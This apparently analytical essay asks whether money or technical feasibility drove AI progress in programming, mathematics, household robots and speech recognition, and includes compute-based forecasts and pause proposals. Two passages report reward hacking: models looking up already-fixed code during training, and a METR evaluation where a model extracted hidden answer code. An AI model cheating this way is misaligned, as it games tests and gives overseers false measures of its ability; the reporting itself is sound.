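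There is also a selection problem, similar to the one Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox. Researchers mostly measure progress on tasks that are easy to score. AI may have improved a great deal at some open-ended tasks without anyone having a good way to show it, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

The record so far does not show whether the rule works because of feasibility or funding. Easy checking makes training more effective, but it also attracts funders, who can see within weeks whether a project is working. A better test would be a task that is easy to check but that few people want to pay for, such as the program for reading parish registers. Volunteers have already transcribed many registers, and software could compare the program's output with theirs. If small teams quickly solve tasks like that with existing methods, the rule reflects feasibility. If such tasks stay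 unsolved until somebody spends as much on them as on code, much of the rule's success is due to funding.

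## Why did code and mathematics advance before household robots?

Programs and proofs are easy to check automatically, but AI companies have also spent far more on the models that write them than on household robots. The order of the advances alone therefore can't show whether money or technical difficulty mattered more.

The timing of funding gives some evidence about whether a lack of money was holding a field back. If it was, progress should speed up soon after funding rises. If progress starts before funding rises, or little happens afterward, something else was probably in the way. This test is rough because investors often put in more money only after seeing a promising result, and some work takes years to show results.

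### How laboratories buy programming tasks

To improve a language model's programming by trial and error, a laboratory needs many tasks that software can score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and start-ups about where these tasks come from. In a typical task, the model receives a copy of a software project that has a bug, along with tests, some of which fail. The model edits the code, software runs the tests, and training reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that passed. The industry's term for the files and tools the model works with is "environment".

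Laboratories make some training tasks themselves and buy others from specialist firms, mostly for $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a website for the model to practise on costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

Good tasks are hard to make. Buyers want tasks that the model passes at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, but not every time. Models can also cheat, for example by looking up a later version of the project where the bug is already fixed. Sellers told Barber and Denain that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work became a struggle as orders grew, so a bigger budget doesn't immediately produce more good tasks.

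Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing has a stake in this market because it invested in Bespoke Labs, which sells environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

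The compute needed to train on these tasks usually costs more than the tasks themselves. Mechanize, the company run by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, estimates that the compute costs about $2,400 per task. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each gets 500,000 tasks and needs $1.2 billion of compute to train on them. At $200 each, it gets five million tasks and needs $12 billion of compute. That is about three times the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories conclude that cheap tasks waste compute.

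Companies were willing to pay because they expected revenue. If AI made a million programmers 10% more productive, and each costs an employer $150,000 a year, that would be worth $15 billion a year. Programmers also try new tools readily and can quickly see whether the code works. One seller told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and programming is both. Anthropic, which counts programmers among its main customers, had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025.

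Investors followed the AI laboratories in putting money into training data. AfterQuery, which sells such data, was worth $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. But Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes buyers who now measure whether each purchase improves their models and blacklist suppliers of poor data.

AI had made progress in programming before this market existed, and Codex could write simple programs in 2021. Progress then sped up as laboratories spent more on reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, Anthropic's best model fixed 49% in October 2024 and 81% in November 2025. The exact scores may be unreliable, because OpenAI later found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked and stopped using the test.

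Money probably sped up AI progress in programming once early models had shown that the capability was worth paying for. The purchase that helped most is harder to identify. Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major gains of the preceding months to more compute for reinforcement learning, but laboratories were also buying more training tasks at the time, and neither is much use without the other.

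### Small funds for mathematics and large general models

Little money went to AI for mathematics in particular:

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AIMO Prize | $10 million | Open models that solve Olympiad problems |
| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | Research grants and tools |
| Investors in Harmonic | $295 million | Models that produce computer-checked proofs |
| Investors in Axiom | $200 million in March 2026 | Computer-checked proofs, including for software |
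| OpenAI's research and development compute | About $19 billion in 2026 | Models for every purpose |

XTX Markets, a trading company, paid for the prize and started the fund. According to UCLA, the fund received 280 applications in its first round and awarded a total of $18 million to 29 of them. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs the fund, later announced another $13.5 million. At the rate Barber and Denain cite, OpenAI spends the two amounts combined, $31.5 million, on research and development compute in about 15 hours.

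The start-ups had more to spend, and for a while they kept up with the large laboratories. Harmonic had no revenue when it raised its latest $120 million, according to *Robinhood CEO’s math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion*. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* reports that the company's model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, with proofs that a computer could check. That score is gold-medal standard, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reached that summer with general language models.

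Axiom had proofs in peer-reviewed journals by May 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). But its investors were partly betting on uses in programming. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes the company's plan to use the same kind of proof to check the growing amount of AI-written code.

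The most important results of 2026 came from the large laboratories. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

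AI improved quickly at mathematics. djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad were headline news as recently as mid-2025, and that a few years earlier people mocked leading models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably.

Once the models existed, the theorems were cheap. The average October result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole exercise cost

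4,000 × $100 to 4,000 × $1,000 = $400,000 to $4 million

or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The total leaves out at least one major result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI obtained outside its standard procedure and which probably took much more compute.

The AI for Math Fund could have paid for all those attempts, but not for the model. Most of the money behind the 2026 results therefore came from the general research budgets of a few large companies. These companies did not spend it to sell theorems, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although the ideas may become useful later. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks was shrinking because practice on them improved other skills less than practice on code did.

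Money limited AI for mathematics because nobody who wanted only theorems could afford a frontier model. Doubling the dedicated grants would hardly have changed that. A small fund can still help with work that large companies neglect. Lean, the language in which OpenAI published many of its proofs, depends on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems built largely by volunteers. The formal version of the zeta result uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

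### What household robots can do at the end of 2026

Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than 20 years, but no robot on sale can do most household chores by itself. The closest product is probably NEO, a human-shaped robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). A person in a virtual reality headset controls the robot that buyers get, according to Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

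Software is now a more obvious problem for household robots than hardware. NEO's hands can sense touch and control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable software before it can handle everyday chores alone. A robot that can put away the dishes with an operator may drop a glass without one, and customers will tolerate that far less often than programmers tolerate a failed test.

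### The price of physical data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robot companies have no comparable record of physical actions, so they have to create one, usually by having an operator steer a robot through a task while it logs its movements and sensor readings.

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its first general robot model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of such data. If an operator and a robot together cost $50 an hour, which is an assumption, that data cost only $500,000. But a robot may need much more. A large language model trains on roughly 11 trillion words, which would take 1.2 billion hours to read aloud. The same number of hours of robot data would cost

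1.2 billion × $50 = $60 billion

Robots will probably need far less data than this, because they can start from a model that already recognises objects and follows instructions. They may also learn something from ordinary video. Nobody knows how much data a reliable household robot requires, so nobody can say what the data would cost.

For a long time, few investors were interested in robotics. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes the roboticist Eric Jang, who said that past experience led investors to expect poor returns. Fewer people worked on robots, and companies kept what they learned to themselves. In an online discussion of the article, one engineer pointed out that anybody can develop software on a $2,000 laptop, while experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at perhaps $100,000.

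That changed in 2024. Figure, which builds human-shaped robots, raised $675 million that February and more than $1 billion in September 2025. Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in November 2024 and $600 million a year later. Investors were still funding robotics in mid-2026, when AlleyWatch's *The 12 Largest US Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) named "physical intelligence" as one of the month's themes.

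Those four rounds alone come to about $2.7 billion. At $50 an hour, that could buy 54 million hours of data, or 5,400 times what Physical Intelligence used in 2024. Collecting it in one year would take about 27,000 full-time operators, each with a robot. Hiring and equipping that many people takes time, so even a very rich company would need several years.

A company can share the cost of collecting data with its customers by selling them robots that still need operators. If 10,000 households each used one for ten hours a week, the robots would generate about five million hours of data a year. At $499 a month, each household would pay less than $12 an hour for the robot and operator together, so the company might well lose money on the service and treat the loss as the price of the data. It would also need permission to record inside people's homes, and Mielnik mentions that the operators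 already raise privacy concerns.

### What the timing suggests

| | Programming | Mathematics | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money aimed at the field | Tens of millions a year from one laboratory for tasks, perhaps much more by 2026 | About $500 million for two start-ups, and small funds | At least $2.7 billion in 2024 and 2025 |
| Existing data | Huge amounts of public code | Papers, textbooks and Mathlib | Very little |
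| When funding rose | 2025, for tasks | 2025–2026 for start-ups; earlier for general models | 2024 |
| What followed | Rapid gains within about a year | Major results, mostly from general models | Better robots that still need operators |

Robotics attracted several times as much dedicated funding as AI for mathematics, but AI advanced much further in mathematics. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies simply solved whatever investors paid them to solve. The models that companies were already building for chatbots and programming could also be used for mathematics, but they can do only part of a robot's job.

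By the timing test, a lack of money does not look like the main obstacle to household robots now, since nearly three years of large investments have not made them reliable. This evidence is still weak, because much of that time was spent building robots and collecting data. Google's self-driving cars took 11 years to carry the public without a driver, even with steady funding. If companies have tens of millions of hours of robot data by 2029 and the robots still break glasses, they probably need a better method. If the robots do become reliable, they might have arrived sooner had companies collected the data earlier.

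How much time more funding would have saved depends on when it came. Physical Intelligence built its 2024 model on one already trained on pictures and text. A company with $2.7 billion in 2015 would have had nothing comparable to start from, and might have spent the money much as DARPA did on its self-driving vehicle in the 1980s. More money in 2021 or 2022 could plausibly have saved a year or two.

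### A possible funding gap today

Accurate speech recognition in the languages of poorer countries may already be feasible but underfunded. It would let people who can't read use a phone to describe symptoms to a clinic or ask about crop prices. Many people who need it can't pay much, so companies have little reason to prioritize it.

Speech recognition in many more languages is arguably feasible because the method already works in English, and the main thing missing is recordings with accurate transcripts, which money can buy. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, or roughly $240 an hour. At that price, 1,000 hours in each of 300 languages would cost about $73 million. That is more than twice the size of the AI for Math Fund, but OpenAI spends as much on research compute in a day and a half.

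The case against is that somebody may already be paying for it. In November 2025, Meta released a free speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. In 78% of them it got fewer than one character in ten wrong. That may sound good, but if errors fell at random and exactly one character in ten was wrong, a five-letter word would come out right only

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but a clinic would still want something better.

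General models might also learn these languages without special effort, as they did with mathematics. The $73 million would then bring the capability forward by only a year or two, which could still be worthwhile for millions of people. For some languages, money may not be the main obstacle, because speakers do not agree on how to spell words or too few people can write transcripts.

A funder could test fairly cheaply whether lack of money is holding back speech recognition in some languages. It could list 60 languages with similar amounts of existing data, choose 30 at random, and pay for recordings only in those. If their error rates fell much further than the others' over the next two years, lack of money was holding them back. If both groups improved equally, the general models would have produced the same improvement without the funding.

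## How much would slower spending delay capabilities from here on?

Estimates of how much slower spending would delay AI capabilities come from models that take spending as an input and output a date. They rely on models because nobody can test the effect of funding on AI as a whole, the way a funder can test whether a lack of money is holding back speech recognition in 60 languages.

### Cotra's forecast and the budgets since

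In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, built a well-known model of this kind. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the model's assumptions. The most expensive published training run had cost about $1 million, and a single buyer might eventually spend up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP on one. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and the compute needed would halve every two to three years as methods improved.

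At those rates, the cost of a capability falls only 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year, so multiplying the budget by ten brings the capability forward by about four years. Later measurements by Whitfill and colleagues imply that the cost falls 5.2-fold a year, which reduces the difference to 1.4 years. Cotra's model therefore seems to have overstated the effect of budgets on dates by a factor of roughly three. Cotra had warned that the estimate for better methods was the least researched part of the model.

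Training AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, cost $1 million and took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a frontier run at about $500 million, which means that budgets had doubled every eight months since AlphaStar. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, or 3,800 times as many as AlphaStar. If that run cost about $500 million, developers spent 500 times as much and got about eight times as much compute per dollar.

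The rise is smaller if companies had already done more expensive runs in secret. Hadshar quotes Cotra's guess that such runs cost $2–8 million in 2020, in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

Budgets cannot keep doubling every eight months for long. At that pace, a single training run would cost 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion, in around 2032. Final training runs are only a small part of research spending, which also covers experiments. If they are a tenth of it, a project's total spending would reach 1% of GDP in around 2030.

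### The link between compute and time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons mostly on programming, machine learning and computer security tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

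For compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending on experiments and training from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings from its years as a nonprofit and Epoch AI's later estimates. They converted the dollars into operations, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI had used and what it paid for them. On a logarithmic chart, compute and time horizon both rise in nearly straight lines at nearly the same rate.

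Two lines can rise together without one causing the other. To get from the pattern to a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assumed the law of idea production described earlier. More compute then lengthens the time horizon in two ways: it allows larger training runs, and it pays for experiments that improve methods. If compute grows at the rate g, the result is

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

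Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. With their estimate of 0.454 for γ and the ratio of 0.95 given earlier for λ/β, the horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's does too.

This works only if γ stays the same as models get larger and methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues tested that within two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where methods hardly vary. They fitted a single slope to 30 measurements and let each family start from a different level on each test. The slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they adjusted for models whose size did not suit the amount of training data.

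That is a good fit over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the evidence is limited. It comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from scores on other tests. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

### What OpenAI's spending plan implies

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Under this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI then reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

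Slower growth delays harder milestones more. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A capability due one year after that, at the start of 2029, would take three years and arrive two years late. One due at the start of 2031 would take nine years and arrive six years late. Reaching 80% reliability takes longer than reaching 50%, so more of the work falls in the slow period and the delay is longer.

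If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, slower spending delays a 50% success rate on one-week tasks by about seven years, compared with two years in the main version.

These delays are much larger than most of those in the earlier sections because the slowdown is permanent. Halving a field's money without changing its growth rate sets it back by a fixed number of months, while slower compute growth puts it further behind every year.

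### If researchers could replace chips

The forecast assumes that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits how fast methods improve. In Whitfill and colleagues' other version, which also counts researchers, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute in that version cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring makes little difference.

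AI systems that do research could make much more difference, because a laboratory can run many copies of them. The model assumes that they cannot keep speeding up progress without extra compute. If they can, slower spending would delay capabilities much less than the model estimates.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These rates give very different predictions for mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. Seven months later, the best models should have reached:

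| Doubling time | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 11 hours |
| 131 days | 17 hours |
| 89 days | 28 hours |

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, almost exactly what the slowest trend predicts. However, the 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes all three predictions. The model also cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The 11.3-hour estimate treats attempts that involved cheating as failures. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

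So the 2026 measurements neither support nor refute the forecast. They could not have tested its main prediction anyway, because under OpenAI's plan compute grows at its old rate until 2028.

The speed-up of 2024 and 2025 is a bigger problem for the theory that time horizons always grow in proportion to compute. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about tenfold a year in that period, up from 3.3-fold a year before, while spending on compute grew no faster than usual.

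According to the article, progress sped up because laboratories had just begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. It took a small share of their compute at first, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. That is no longer possible once it takes a large share, and the article predicts that the old pace will return in 2026 or 2027. By then, AI would have gained about two years of ordinary progress at almost no extra cost. Another advance of that size at the start of the slowdown in 2028 would supply nearly all the progress still needed for one-month tasks, removing most of the four-year delay.

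### How fast compute is growing

The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth appears to have slowed further recently, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Time horizons grew faster after 2024 even though growth in the world's compute had slowed. This is weak evidence against the theory, because chips bought in the rush of 2023 took time to produce better models, and because compute growth did not slow at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

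A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only if the lab takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If compute per dollar rises by half each year, tripling spending annually buys about 4.5 times as much compute each year. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would be using half of it by mid-2028. Other companies want those chips too, so OpenAI's compute growth will probably have to slow towards the world's rate around then. In the model, slowing compute growth from the historical three- to fourfold a year to 2.5-fold lengthens the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to nearly ten.

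The sums involved also suggest a slowdown in spending growth before 2030. Fourfold annual growth would take Anthropic's spending on compute from nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to $640 billion in the same quarter of 2029, or more than $2.5 trillion a year. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had signed commitments of up to $1.4 trillion over eight years. If OpenAI's spending on research compute, about $19 billion in 2026, tripled every year, research alone would use up that amount during 2030, and any further contracts would need more funding.

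Customers are paying for a growing part of this spending. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the two companies' combined revenue rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Forecasters who expected spending to level off at a few billion dollars would already have been wrong, so 2028 is only a rough guess for when growth will slow.

### Working with a tenth of the compute

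An outright cut in compute delays capabilities more than slower growth does. Suppose two laboratories have the same models and methods, but one's compute stops growing while the other's falls to a tenth of its former level and stays there. The same law of idea production gives a rough estimate of how much more slowly the second would progress.

Each year, training adds C·A to the total effective compute behind a laboratory's models, where C is its training compute and A is the quality of its methods. With C fixed, the total and A end up growing at about the same percentage rate. If the smaller laboratory improves N times more slowly, it must reach any given capability with methods that are 10/N times as good, to make up for its smaller training runs. Its methods improve more slowly for two reasons. Fewer experiments slow them by a factor of 10^λ, and having to find better methods slows them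 by a further (10/N)^β. Together these must equal N, so

N = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

If λ and β are both 0.5, N is about 4.6, and two years of progress take more than nine years. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which allow for uncertainty about the exponents, give a median of about six years, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 years.

The result depends heavily on compute staying fixed. If a field has a tenth of the compute but that compute keeps growing 3.75-fold a year, the field is only 1.7 years behind under the earlier whole-field formula.

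*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) presents a group of economic models of a single laboratory. It assumes that the speed of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving that compute cuts the speed to 71% of its previous level. The models cover the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months and it uses half of that compute for capability research, this period lasts 18 months.

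Because of the square root, the laboratory's research speed from compute alone doubles every 12 months. If it uses only x% of its compute for capability research, the time T in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

For a share of 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the same figure. Halving research therefore costs only about four months. The formula also gives the other times in this table, and the last column shows what happens if total compute never grows:

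| Share of compute for capability research | Total compute doubles every six months | Total compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 32 months |
| 25% | 22 months | 45 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 100 months |

With fixed compute, a tenfold cut makes progress 3.2 times slower in Gan's model, a smaller slowdown than in the other calculation. The model has no separate term for the smaller training runs. Its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. For example, the 18 months is a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

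### What the proposals to slow down would require

Several 2026 proposals to pace AI development rely on estimates like these. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes one from the AI Futures Project that would reserve at least 70% of a laboratory's compute for customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, so according to the table the period would last 33 months instead of 18.

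Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that slowing down could give safety work an extra year or two. In Gan's model, a laboratory gains one extra year by cutting capability research from 50% to about 8% of its compute, and two extra years by cutting it to less than 2%. Gan calculates that a common rule chosen in the laboratories' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months. By the formula, they would have to cut capability research to about 0.06% of their compute, because their total compute would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time.

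The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore expects it to have no effect on speed.

### Whether a pause stores up compute

If companies keep installing chips during a pause, they can move faster when it ends. In Gan's model, a laboratory that waits a year has four times as much compute at the end of it. It could then follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it goes back to using half, the time is given by

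2^(T/12) = 2^(12/12) + 1.83 = 3.83

which makes T about 23 months, counted from the start of the pause. So a pause of 12 months delays the end of the period by only five. To keep the full 12 months, the laboratory would have to hold capability research at an eighth of its compute after the pause. Gan suggests using the rest for safety research.

The objection is strong if compute keeps doubling. But companies buy chips partly to train better models, and a long pause would give them less reason to order more. If their compute stopped growing during the pause, the full 12-month delay would remain. They would probably keep buying some chips to serve customers, so the delay would be between five and 12 months. Methods would also take some months to catch up, as they do after any sudden rise in compute.

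Past AI winters are a rough test of how slower spending affects capabilities, because computers kept improving while research on some problems nearly stopped. When machine translation research revived in the late 1980s, computers were far more powerful than in 1966, but good translations still took more than 20 years. Image recognition improved more suddenly with AlexNet in 2012, about five years after graphics cards became easy to program.

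Both cases differ a lot from a pause, though. Researchers were free to use the available computers, but most did not know what to do with them. After a pause today, laboratories would already have methods that improve with more compute, so a rapid catch-up is more likely than the history of translation suggests.

Growing compute also makes a pause harder to enforce. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's. When the pause begins, the country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in compute, it would need less than six months, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, both countries have good reason to keep to an agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States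 and China, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. To last those five years, the agreement would probably have to limit how many new chips each country installs as well as what it trains.
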